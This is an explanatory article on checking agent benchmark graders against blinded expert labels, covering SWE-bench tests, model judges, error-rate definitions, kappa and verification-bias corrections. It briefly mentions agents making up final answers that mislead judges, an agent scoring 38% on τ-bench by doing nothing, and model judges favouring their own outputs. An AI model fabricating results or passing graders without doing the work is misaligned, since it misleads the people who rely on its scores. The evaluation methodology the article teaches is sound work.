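# Checking agent benchmark graders against blinded expert labels, and estimating their errors on unseen work

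## What a benchmark score claims and where it can be wrong

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks together with a grader, an automatic procedure that decides whether an AI agent completed each task. An agent is a language model plus the software that gives it tools and carries out its requests, so one model in two different programs makes two agents. The agent works through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands or clicking through a website. Each attempt leaves a record, called the trajectory, which contains the agent's actions, the output of its tools and the final result. The benchmark score is normally the share of attempts that the grader accepts.

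A score of 60% is therefore a summary of the grader's verdicts. People quote it as a measure of what an agent can do, which is valid only if those verdicts are right and the tasks resemble the work the reader has in mind.

### One code repair, from attempt to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests coding agents on 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue, typically a bug report, and the project's complete code. It returns a patch, which is a file of edits. The benchmark applies the patch and runs tests written by the project's developers. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place, so they check the repair. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken existing behavior. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes, so a partial fix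 counts the same as no patch (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026).

One of the tasks comes from seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. The task is to make PolyFit, a function that fits a polynomial curve to data, handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines one agent's attempt. The agent's patch removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two columns have different lengths. The developers' test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values, and the patch passed, so the grader counted the task as resolved. Yu and colleagues then wrote a test in which only x has a missing value. The developers' fix passes it, but the agent's patch raises the error instead of fitting a curve.

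*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes developer tests as necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but a wrong patch may pass too. The seaborn case fits the claim that a wrong patch may pass. But the claim that a correct patch must pass is too strong as a general rule. OpenAI had 93 professional developers review SWE-bench and, according to Yu and colleagues, found tests so specific, or so unrelated to the issue, that they could reject correct solutions.

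### Programmatic graders and model judges

A programmatic grader consists of tests, rules or checks on the final state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its work by announcing that it has booked a flight. The programmatic check ignores the announcement and looks for a reservation in the database. Such graders are fast and cheap, and mostly give the same verdict twice. They are also brittle. On CORE-Bench, a grader expecting "96.124991…" penalised an answer of "96.12". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% there, and 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model less constraining software. (The grader cannot take the blame for the whole difference, since the software changed too.)

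A model judge is a language model that reads all or part of the trajectory and decides whether the attempt succeeded. It suits tasks with too many acceptable results to list in a script. But what it reads can mislead it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, note that WebVoyager's judge, an earlier one for web tasks, relies on the agent's final answer, which the agent may have made up. A model judge's verdicts can also vary between runs on the same input. When Rosset and colleagues ran their own judge repeatedly with identical prompts, its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance.

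These differences matter for how one goes looking for errors. They make no difference to how one counts them.

### The two inferences

Someone who reads "60%" and concludes that the agent will do about 60% of such work acceptably is assuming two things. The first is that a competent person would agree with the grader's verdicts on the same attempts, which is internal validity. The second is that the results on the tested tasks will hold for untested work, which is external validity. The seaborn patch is a failure of internal validity because the grader's verdict was wrong on a task that was tested.

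The terms internal and external validity are older than agent benchmarks. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, used them to sort the evaluation failures that 107 survey papers had described across machine learning. Sources differ somewhat on what each term covers. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) counts having too few examples as a fault of internal validity, alongside false labels. Comparing a grader with experts addresses only the part of internal validity that concerns wrong verdicts, not the problem of too few examples.

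*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides external validity into steps with separate conditions. A score generalizes to fresh tasks from the same source only if the tested tasks are independent of the model, randomly sampled, and numerous enough. It generalizes to other benchmarks of the same kind only if performance stays stable when the tasks change, and to an activity in general, such as image classification or software repair, only if the benchmark represents that activity. Even a modest step can fail, as the paper shows with the example of researchers who rebuilt ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by imitating the original collection method. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking held.

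SWE-bench shows where a similar gap could arise for agents. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files and made at least one failing test pass. The remaining tasks are bugs in well-maintained projects, fixed by people who also wrote tests. Even with a perfect grader, the score would not measure how well an agent does in a neglected codebase with no tests.

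Some faults are hard to assign to either of the two inferences. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark. It scored 38% because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and doing nothing leaves the database in the correct state. An expert who saw only the unchanged booking might agree with the grader, but the trajectory would show that the customer got no reply. The result of comparing a grader with experts therefore depends on what the experts look at and what they have to decide.

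### Grader against expert

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, and experts who do not know the grader's verdicts label every one. In practice, they label a sample and estimate the rest. The numbers are invented. "Good" means that the experts accept the attempt.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Grader rejects | 32 | 368 | 400 |
| Total | 542 | 458 | 1,000 |

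Each measure of the grader's performance is one of these counts divided by another, and most mistakes come from dividing by the wrong count.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rate: attempts the grader accepts | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| True rate: attempts the experts accept | 542 / 1,000 | 54.2% |
| False acceptance rate: bad attempts that the grader accepts | 90 / 458 | 19.7% |
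| False rejection rate: good attempts that the grader rejects | 32 / 542 | 5.9% |
| Wrong share among accepted: accepted attempts that are bad | 90 / 600 | 15% |
| Discrimination gap: acceptance rate on good work minus that on bad | 94.1% − 19.7% | 74.4 points |

The discrimination gap, also called Youden's index, is 100 points for a perfect grader and zero for a grader that accepts good and bad work equally often.

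The judged rate is only 5.8 points above the true rate, although the grader misjudged 122 attempts, because its 32 wrong rejections offset some of its 90 wrong acceptances. A score can even equal the true rate when many of the verdicts are wrong, so a score that looks about right is weak evidence that the grader is accurate.

The table also assumes that every attempt has a clear answer, which isn't always true in real benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded failures into genuine agent failures, good work that the grader rejected, broken tasks and unclear cases. Of these, only the rejected good work belongs with the 32. Failure on a task that no agent could complete, because a website blocked agents or the stored answer was out of date, doesn't show whether the grader recognises good work.

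*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service work in regulated industries, includes a real table of this kind. It compares one expert's labels on 120 attempts by a single agent with a model judge's verdicts. The judge accepted 23 good attempts and 10 bad ones, and rejected 4 good and 83 bad. The judged rate was therefore 27.5% and the true rate 22.5%, with a false acceptance rate of 10.8% (10 of 93) and a false rejection rate of 14.8% (4 of 27). These figures are rough because they rest on one expert's labels and small counts, and *CXBench* does not extend them to other agents.

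### The same grader, a different wrong share

The *CXBench* judge accepted 10.8% of bad attempts, about half the invented grader's 19.7%. Yet 10 of the 33 attempts it accepted were bad, a wrong share of 30.3%, which is about twice the invented grader's 15%. The wrong share was higher because the agent in *CXBench* produced mostly bad work, so even a low rate of accepting bad attempts let through many compared with the few good ones. If the true rate had been 54.2%, the same two error rates would have given a wrong share of under 10%.

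Write $p$ for the true rate, $a$ for the false acceptance rate and $r$ for the false rejection rate. Then

$$\text{wrong share among accepted} = \frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,(1-r)}$$

The top line is the bad work that gets through, and the bottom line is everything that gets through, in other words the judged rate. Holding the invented grader at its 19.7% and 5.9% and changing only the agent gives this:

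| True rate | Judged rate | Wrong share among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 65.3% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 45.5% |
| 54.2% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| 80% | 79.2% | 5.0% |

The grader's two error rates are the same in all four rows, but the share of accepted attempts that are bad falls from about two in three for the weakest agent to one in twenty for the strongest. So a share measured on one agent is no guide to the share for an agent of different ability. The error rates are better candidates for reuse, but they are constant in the table only by assumption and may also change from agent to agent.

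A poor grader also makes agents look more alike than they are. The true rates of the weakest and strongest agents differ by 70 points, but their judged rates differ by 52. The ratio of those two differences is the discrimination gap.

### What people call the "false positive rate"

Published checks use "FPR" for several different quantities, sometimes within a single paper. When Rosset and colleagues compare their judge with human labels, "FPR" means the false acceptance rate, which is 1% on one set of trajectories and 8% on another. They also re-examine 30 attempts that human annotators for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had labelled successful. They consider 8 of them failures and report an FPR of about 0.27. Here "FPR" means the share of accepted attempts that were wrongly accepted, with the annotators treated as the grader. Finally, they check the graders of existing benchmarks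 against their own model judge. The "FPR" of 0.60 for WebVoyager's grader on one agent therefore measures disagreement between two automatic graders, without any human labels.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a "false-positive rate" of 1.85% for incorrect patches that pass the tests. Its divisor is the number of test-passing patches, so this too is the share of accepted patches that are wrong. Comparing it with a false acceptance rate requires knowing how many of all the tested patches were incorrect.

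The meaning of "false positive" can also reverse, depending on which outcome counts as positive. *CXBench* reports its results first with success as the positive class and then with failure as the positive class, which is reasonable if the judge's job is to catch failures. Under the second convention, a false positive is good work that the judge rejects. For the invented grader, "false positive rate" could therefore mean 19.7%, 15% or 5.9%. Some papers count defects in the grader instead of attempts. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 24 "false negatives" and 2 "false positives" among 28 defects in its own grader, and a single defect may affect the grading of any number of attempts.

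*KernelAudit* (2026), which checks graders of AI-written code for graphics processors, avoids ambiguity by calling the errors "misses" and "false rejects" and giving the denominator of each rate. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) reports the complementary rates, which are the share of wrong patches that a test suite detects and the share of correct patches that it accepts. It averages these shares over 619 tasks, so a task with three wrong patches counts as much as one with thirty, whereas pooling all the patches would give the task with thirty more weight. In any other paper, it is safer to identify an error rate by its denominator than by its name.

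### What it means to calibrate a grader

Calibrating a grader means measuring its errors against expert labels and, if necessary, correcting the score for them. In most writing on machine learning, a model is instead called well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A test suite can be calibrated in the first sense even though it gives no confidence levels. A model judge that assigned a 54.2% chance of success to each of the 1,000 attempts above would be perfectly calibrated in the second sense, but it would be useless as a grader because it would not distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

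Anthropic uses "calibrate" in the expert-label sense when it advises developers to calibrate model judges closely against human experts. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, uses the word the same way. Its calibration set consists of attempts labeled by both a model judge and experts who did not know which agent had done the work. The judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.87, and the two experts agreed with each other at 0.93. Both figures are high, but kappa combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections into one number, and correcting a score requires a separate rate for each.

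Developers also use such comparisons to improve the grader, as *CXBench* did when it refined its judge after seeing where the expert disagreed. This is sensible, but a refined judge is a new grader, and the earlier comparison does not measure its error rates.

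## Collecting expert labels that can serve as a standard

In the invented table of 1,000 attempts, the "good" and "bad" columns were given. In a real check, people fill them in, and if the question they answer is flawed or they know something beforehand that sways them, the resulting mistakes look like grader errors. The steps, in order, are to fix the question, choose the experts, write their instructions, hide what could sway them, have them label independently, and settle their disagreements. Whoever runs the check freezes this procedure and the grader before collecting the labels that count.

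### The question and the people who answer it

An expert can judge whether work is correct, whether it is acceptable as delivered, or whether it is better than a colleague's. These judgments can easily differ. A spreadsheet can be correct but too untidy to send to a client, and one report can be better than another even if neither is usable.

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts see a request with its reference files and rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human professional's deliverable 47.6% of the time. The share of its work that was acceptable may differ, because a deliverable can lose to an experienced professional's and still be good enough. A grader's false acceptance rate can't be calculated from these rankings until someone decides which outcomes count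 as acceptance.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much expert labels depend on the question the experts are asked. It tests agents on staged analyses of industrial quality problems, in which the agent must not run the next analysis if a check fails. For example, if a measuring gauge is too imprecise, the agent should not draw conclusions from its readings. The benchmark's scorer reads the record of computations and counts any forbidden one as an error. The experts instead judged whether the final report relied on the invalid evidence. Of 32 attempts that the scorer had failed for not stopping or changing course, 17 ended in a report that relied on that evidence. In the other 15, the report withheld the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted. A scorer can therefore apply its own rule correctly every time, and experts who are asked a related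 but different question can still disagree with about half of its rejections.

Credentials are the easier part of choosing experts. For GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Peng and colleagues used certified Black Belts in Lean Six Sigma, the quality-improvement method behind the tasks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used three chief physicians, none of whom had helped write the grading criteria. Excluding people who wrote the criteria is sensible because they know what they meant and may not notice where the wording differs from it.

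The labeling instructions have to say which standard experts should apply, because credentials don't determine it. One rule in DMAIC-Bench requires a gauge to distinguish at least five levels of the thing it measures. In a private collection of real projects, Peng and colleagues found that only 16 of 63 gauge studies had applied that rule. An expert who follows the textbook would therefore reject work that many colleagues would approve.

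The instructions also have to specify what evidence the experts see. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, removing the screenshots from 150 recorded attempts changed 12 verdicts by one model judge and 13 by another. The first judge then detected 8 wrongly rejected attempts instead of 14, and the second detected 6 instead of 10. A human expert without the screenshots would be missing the same evidence. The audit also tested its written codebook on eight attempts and then excluded them from the analysis. This is worth copying because labels made while the rules are still changing shouldn't be mixed with later ones.

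### What to hide, and how it leaks

Hiding who produced the work prevents experts from marking it up or down because it came from a person or a particular company's model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but did not change the content, and warn that experts may still have recognised the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

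Editing such traces away has a drawback, because style and formatting are part of what GDPval's experts judge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses the GDPval tasks with model judges in place of people, goes further and gives the judges extracted, identity-masked content with rendered images of the files. That lowers the risk of recognition, but the judges no longer see exactly what a client would receive. An easier precaution is to ask the experts, after they have labelled everything, to guess who made each item. If they guess well, the blinding failed, and the report of the check should include that.

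Hiding the grader's verdict keeps experts from deferring to it, and keeps those who know they are auditing a grader from looking for its mistakes. The composition of the sample can still reveal the verdict. The computer-use audit drew only on attempts that the benchmarks had recorded as failures, so anyone who knew how the sample was drawn knew the benchmark's verdict on every item. Its two human groups were blind to the two model judges' outputs and to each other's labels, but apparently not to the verdicts under audit. Including some accepted attempts would have kept the sample from revealing the verdicts.

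DMAIC-Bench's reviewers worked from sealed packets, and their sample mixed decisions that the scorer had marked right with decisions it had marked wrong. Peng and colleagues describe the blinding as "procedural blinding on a shared filesystem", which suggests that instructions, rather than access controls, kept the reviewers from seeing the answers. That is weaker than giving reviewers a machine without the answers on it, but much better than no blinding.

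Experts should also not know one another's labels. Otherwise a senior colleague's opinion can influence the others, and their agreement may not reflect independent judgment. Experts can learn one another's labels through a shared comment column or a conversation at lunch. When two teams each give one label per attempt, as in the computer-use audit, agreement between the teams doesn't show how often two individuals would have disagreed.

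### Settling disagreements and freezing the protocol

Experts who label independently will sometimes disagree, so the protocol needs a rule for choosing the final label. Three experts can settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote, but if there are only two and they disagree, someone else has to decide.

The labels in the computer-use audit would be a poor standard for testing a model judge, because they came partly from other models. People reviewed 104 of the 150 attempts: all 74 on which the two model judges had disagreed, and 30 on which they had agreed. The remaining 46 kept the label the models had agreed on. When the two groups of human reviewers disagreed, a majority vote decided the label. Two groups that disagree can't form a majority, so the deciding votes presumably came from the model judges. This approach reduces the work for reviewers and is reasonable for estimating how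 often benchmarks go wrong.

DMAIC-Bench developed and tested its scorer in separate studies. In the first, three experts reviewed 30 decision points, and Peng and colleagues used the results to revise the scoring. For the second, they froze the scorer and the protocol and drew 60 decisions from 12 industrial cases and 11 agents, excluding every attempt used in the first study. The agent should have stopped or changed course in 40 of these decisions and continued in the other 20. Three experts each judged all 60, producing 180 records.

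The expert majority agreed with the benchmark in 39 of the 40 stopping cases but only 16 of the 20 continuing cases. Three of the four disagreements in the continuing cases arose from something in the agent's later work, such as a warning sign it had detected and then dismissed. Peng and colleagues recorded all five disagreements but changed none of the labels. Revising the labels would have turned the test into another round of development, but keeping them means the benchmark still contains some that they now have reason to doubt.

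The two standards give quite different results for the same 60 decisions. The stopping figures are weighted to represent all such decisions by the 11 agents.

| Standard | Correct when the agent should stop | Correct when it should continue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer, reading the computations | 17% | 90% | 73 points |
| Experts, reading the report | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The experts were more lenient when agents should have stopped, because many agents ran a forbidden computation but made no improper use of it. They were stricter when agents should have continued, because 6 of the 20 reports claimed too much after a correct series of steps. By both standards, the agents did worse when they should have stopped, but the size of the gap is uncertain. It was 25 points under the experts' labels, with a 95% interval of 6 to 42 points.

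### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of attempts on which two experts give the same label. It is easy to understand and flatters experts who accept nearly everything, since they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each expert kept their own acceptance rate but ignored the work. Suppose two experts agree on 90 of 100 attempts and each accepts 90. Chance agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is $0.08/0.18$, or 0.44. If each accepts 50 and they still agree on 90, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80.

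The low kappa in the first case reflects a real problem, because the two experts hardly agree on which work is bad. They both accept 85 attempts, both reject 5, and split on 10. The first expert rejects 10 attempts, and the second confirms only 5 of those rejections. In the second case, the first expert rejects 50 and the second confirms 45. The false acceptance rate is calculated only over bad work, so an estimate based on the first pair's labels would be very unreliable.

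In the computer-use audit, the human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 attempts, with a kappa of 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement. Because 74 of the attempts were selected after two model judges disagreed about them, these figures describe agreement on hard cases and probably understate agreement on ordinary ones.

DMAIC-Bench uses Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for three or more raters. Its experts were unanimous on 55 of 60 decisions about whether a report was complete, and on 51 of 60 about whether the agent should have stopped. Yet kappa was lower for completeness (0.69) than for stopping (0.76), presumably because nearly all the reports were complete. The lowest kappa, 0.56, was for whether a report recommended a forbidden action. A single kappa for the whole study would hide these differences, so it is better to publish the counts for each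 question.

Neither measure shows that the experts are right, because three people with the same training can share a misconception and still reach a kappa of 1.

### What expert error does to the grader's apparent error

Suppose a grader is perfect and the experts are not. They wrongly reject 10% of good work and wrongly accept 10% of bad work. Anyone who treats their labels as the truth will blame the grader for each of these mistakes. With 1,000 attempts:

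| | Half the work is good | 90% of the work is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good attempts that experts wrongly reject | 50 | 90 |
| Bad attempts that experts rightly reject | 450 | 90 |
| All attempts that experts reject | 500 | 180 |
| Apparent false acceptance rate of the perfect grader | 10% | 50% |

The perfect grader accepts the wrongly rejected work, as it should, and each such acceptance counts against it. When most work is good, there is little bad work to reject and plenty of good work to reject by mistake, so mistakes make up half of all the rejections. If $p$ is the share of good work and $e$ the experts' error rate in each direction, then

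$$\text{apparent false acceptance rate} = \frac{p\,e}{p\,e + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

The apparent false rejection rate moves the other way. It is also 10% when half the work is good, but falls to 1.2% when 90% is good. Comparison with fallible experts can therefore make a perfect grader appear to accept a much larger share of bad work from a strong agent than from an average one.

Measured error rates reflect the experts' mistakes as well as the grader's. If experts erred 10% of the time in each direction, independently of the grader, the invented grader's false acceptance rate would appear to be 28.3% instead of 19.7%, and its false rejection rate 12.3% instead of 5.9%.

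That depends heavily on the experts' errors being independent of the grader's. Both may accept a well-written report with a wrong number in it, and shared errors make a grader look better than it is. If the experts missed exactly the 90 bad attempts that the invented grader accepted, its apparent false acceptance rate would be zero.

Collecting more labels for each piece of work reduces the effect of independent mistakes. If three experts each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority errs 2.8% of the time. When 90% of the work is good, using the majority label lowers a perfect grader's apparent false acceptance rate from 50% to about 21%, which is still far from the true rate of zero. A majority vote also doesn't correct a misunderstanding that all three experts share.

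Rechecks should include a random sample of the attempts on which expert and grader agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Rechecking only the disagreements saves money, but it biases the result in the grader's favour, because a correction can then only turn a disagreement into an agreement.

### How far professionals agree, and how graders compare

In GDPval, agreement averaged 70.8% between two professionals judging the same deliverable and 65.7% between OpenAI's automated grader and professionals. The measure gives half credit when one verdict is a tie and the other picks a winner. A grader that always returned a tie would therefore score at least 50%, so 50% is a more natural baseline than zero. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above that baseline, about three quarters of the professionals' 20.8 points.

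The five-point gap is an average, so it can conceal a consistent bias. The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less well with people when it judged the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own outputs. A consistent preference for one company's models does not average out over many tasks, as disagreements among professionals partly do. Agreement among professionals and agreement with the grader were both highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a person's, so a check on weak agents would overstate how well the grader agrees with professionals on strong ones. The agreement figures also leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader often could not handle. OpenAI still recommends human experts for the benchmark.

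HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, uses a model judge to decide whether medical answers meet written criteria. Comparisons with physicians there rely on the macro F1 score. For each label, "met" and "not met", F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the items that both grader and physician give that label, $FP$ those that only the grader does, and $FN$ those that only the physician does. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that follows the same protocol, prefers it to accuracy because one label often dominates. If 90% of criteria are met and a grader marks everything "met", its accuracy is 90% but its macro F1 is only 0.47.

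*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that the GPT-4.1 grader reaches a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians, while physicians reach between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. It attributes the grader's modest score largely to physicians disagreeing with one another in about 22.5% of cases. This disagreement limits the score any grader could achieve, but it doesn't show that the grader's errors fall on the contested cases. A grader could match the physicians' average score while failing on items they all agree on, and the paper doesn't establish how graders perform where physicians disagree.

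*JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, compares graders with physicians on 52 cases that overlap with public HealthBench data. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. On 911 items in the Japanese version, two physicians agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.512 and a macro F1 of 0.756. If every item had one right answer and the two erred independently and equally often in both directions, this agreement would imply an error rate of about 14% for each physician, higher than the 10% used in the calculations above.

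The same project's final labels, settled by adjudication, agree with one physician at 0.858 and with the other at 0.898. This is far better than the physicians agree with each other, because the final labels derive from theirs. Comparing a grader's score against the final labels with the physicians' score against each other therefore mixes two different tests. The clinical reasoning benchmark with the three chief physicians avoids this by comparing each physician with a reference built from the other two, and calling in a fourth where those two disagree. Its rule for accepting the grader is less convincing. The grader passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean. A smaller sample gives a wider interval, which makes it easier for a mediocre grader to pass under the second condition.

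Peng and colleagues gave their 60 packets and the experts' questionnaire to three language models. On the 40 stopping cases, the experts found that 45% of the reports relied on invalid evidence, while the models' figures were 72%, 52% and 30%. The model with the 72% figure flagged every report the experts had flagged and half of those they had cleared. The model with the 30% figure flagged only 39% of the reports the experts had flagged. All three models agreed on 34 of the 60 decisions, and those answers matched the expert majority 88% of the time. Accepting the models' labels where all three agree could reduce how much the experts have to read, but roughly one in eight of those labels would be wrong.

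Agreement among models is a poor substitute for expert labels, because models may well share their mistakes. In *Joules-to-GDP*, each pair of the three model judges gave the same verdict on between 72.3% and 77.2% of comparisons. The professionals' agreement was lower, at 70.8%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the models' figures count only exact agreement, without half credit.

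### Work with no single right label

All the calculations so far assume that each attempt is either good or bad and that experts sometimes misjudge it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption fails for many items because rating criteria can have more than one valid reading. The usual practice reduces several human ratings to one "gold label" and counts any different rating as an error, even if it is just as defensible.

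An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of forcing people to pick one answer. For example, an expert may think it reasonable either to accept or to reject an accurate but untidy memo and, when forced to choose, accept it. A model judge that would also allow both answers returns "reject". The comparison counts this as an error, although the expert and the judge agree about the memo. Even if raters are always attentive, forced choices don't show how many of them thought both answers reasonable, so the form has to offer that option, for instance as "maybe".

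In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that moving from one rating per item to three helped more in identifying a good judge than changing the agreement measure. One rating with a "maybe" option did about as well as three without it. The rest of their evidence concerns the toxicity of online comments, which is more a matter of opinion than whether a flight booking exists, so assuming a single correct label per item is reasonable for much agent work.

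Still, professional work has such cases. In DMAIC-Bench, one gauge scored 4.82 where the rule requires 5, and the benchmark's label was to stop. Two experts thought the shortfall was too small to forbid a limited conclusion, and the third left the question undetermined. Other disagreements seem to come from gaps in the instructions. In the first study, the experts split on whether a gauge study of a part's diameter also covers its wall thickness, which a sentence in the guidelines could have settled.

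One way to handle disagreement among experts is to collect several labels per item and keep them all. This distinguishes a grader that agrees with a minority of experts from one that agrees with none. It also takes a lot of expert time. GDPval used nine comparisons per task for each model it plotted, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Over 220 tasks, that is about 2,000 hours of professional time per model, unless the experts ranked several models in one sitting.

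A decision rule stated in advance takes less effort. It might count work as good if most experts accept it, or only if all of them do. The stricter rule makes sense where a bad result does serious harm. Either rule gives each item one label, so the false acceptance and false rejection rates are well defined again, though only relative to that rule.

The third option is to report a range. Suppose that of 1,000 attempts, all the experts accept 480, all reject 400, and they split on 120. The true success rate is then 48% if one objection is enough to reject an attempt and 60% if one approval is enough to accept it. In the computer-use audit, one human group found wrong verdicts in 20.2% of the 104 attempts and the other in 13.5%, and both figures belong beside the final estimate. A wide range may still allow a comparison between agents, since one agent may score higher under every rule. This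 is worth checking before concluding that the labels can't rank the agents.

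## Choosing which attempts to label and computing the error rates

When experts label only a sample of the attempts, the sampling plan (the rule for choosing that sample) determines which error rates can be calculated.

### What a partial set of labels can estimate

The invented grader accepted 600 attempts and rejected 400. If experts label only accepted attempts and find that the wrong share among accepted is 15%, that implies about 90 bad attempts among the 600. The false acceptance rate also depends on how many of the 400 rejected attempts are bad, which nobody knows. The rate could be anywhere from 18.4% (90 in 490), if all 400 are bad, to 100%, if all 400 are good and the grader therefore accepted every bad attempt.

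Labelling only rejected attempts shows how much good work the grader rejected, but not how much bad work it accepted.

| Experts label | What the labels give | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted attempts only | 15% of them are bad | 18.4% to 100% | 0% to 44.0% |
| Rejected attempts only | 8% of them are good | 0% to 62.0% | 5.1% to 100% |
| Both | Both shares | 19.7% | 5.9% |

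More labels of the same kind do not narrow the ranges in the first two rows.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a real audit that came close to the first row. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers of three SWE-bench projects whether they would merge agents' patches. The maintainers reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests but only 31 that had failed. METR's "false positive rate" concerns only patches that passed, so it corresponds to the wrong share among accepted. The 31 failing patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on one of those issues. This gives METR's "false-negative rate" of 3.7%, which differs from the false rejection rate because it divides by the number of issues with failing patches instead of the number of good patches.

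A rough conversion is possible. Five models tried 95 issues each, and about 210 of the 475 attempts failed the tests. METR's averages imply that maintainers would have merged about 100 of the attempts that passed. If 3.7% of the 210 failed attempts were good, the tests rejected about 8 of 108 good patches, or 7%.

Another plan is to run the grader on work whose quality is already known, such as developers' own fixes and deliberately broken copies of them. This gives the two error rates directly, but it can't give the true rate or the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, because whoever built the collection chose the proportions of good and bad work. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a medical course text, makes this point about studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately, and adds that such studies tend to contain clearer cases than doctors see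 in practice. A planted bug may likewise be easier to catch than an agent's plausible mistake.

### Weighting the labels back

In this example, the experts label 100 accepted and 100 rejected attempts, picked at random within each group. They find 15 bad attempts among the accepted and 8 good ones among the rejected. Each label in the accepted group represents six attempts (600/100), and each label in the rejected group represents four (400/100).

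| | Labelled | Each stands for | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, good | 85 | 6 | 510 |
| Accepted, bad | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| Rejected, good | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Rejected, bad | 92 | 4 | 368 |

These are the counts from the earlier table, so the false acceptance rate is again 19.7% (90/458) and the false rejection rate 5.9% (32/542). In general, let $A$ and $R$ be the numbers of accepted and rejected attempts, $w$ the share of labelled accepted attempts that are bad, and $m$ the share of labelled rejected attempts that are good. The false acceptance rate $a$ and the false rejection rate $r$ are then

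$$a = \frac{A\,w}{A\,w + R\,(1-m)} \qquad r = \frac{R\,m}{R\,m + A\,(1-w)}$$

The error rates need to be weighted because rejected attempts make up 40% of the work but half of the 200 labels. Without weights, the calculation counts too many rejected attempts, both the bad ones that the grader correctly rejected and the good ones that it wrongly rejected. This gives an incorrect false acceptance rate of 15/107, or 14.0%, and an incorrect false rejection rate of 8/93, or 8.6%.

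Medical statisticians call this mistake verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors usually send patients for a definitive examination only after a worrying test result. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described the problem and a correction in 1983. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains the correction. For each test result, it takes the proportion of verified patients who have the disease and applies it to the unverified patients with the same result. The table above uses the same arithmetic.

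The bias can be much larger than in the invented example. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an illustration in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Weighting back to all 500 people lowers that estimate to 57%.

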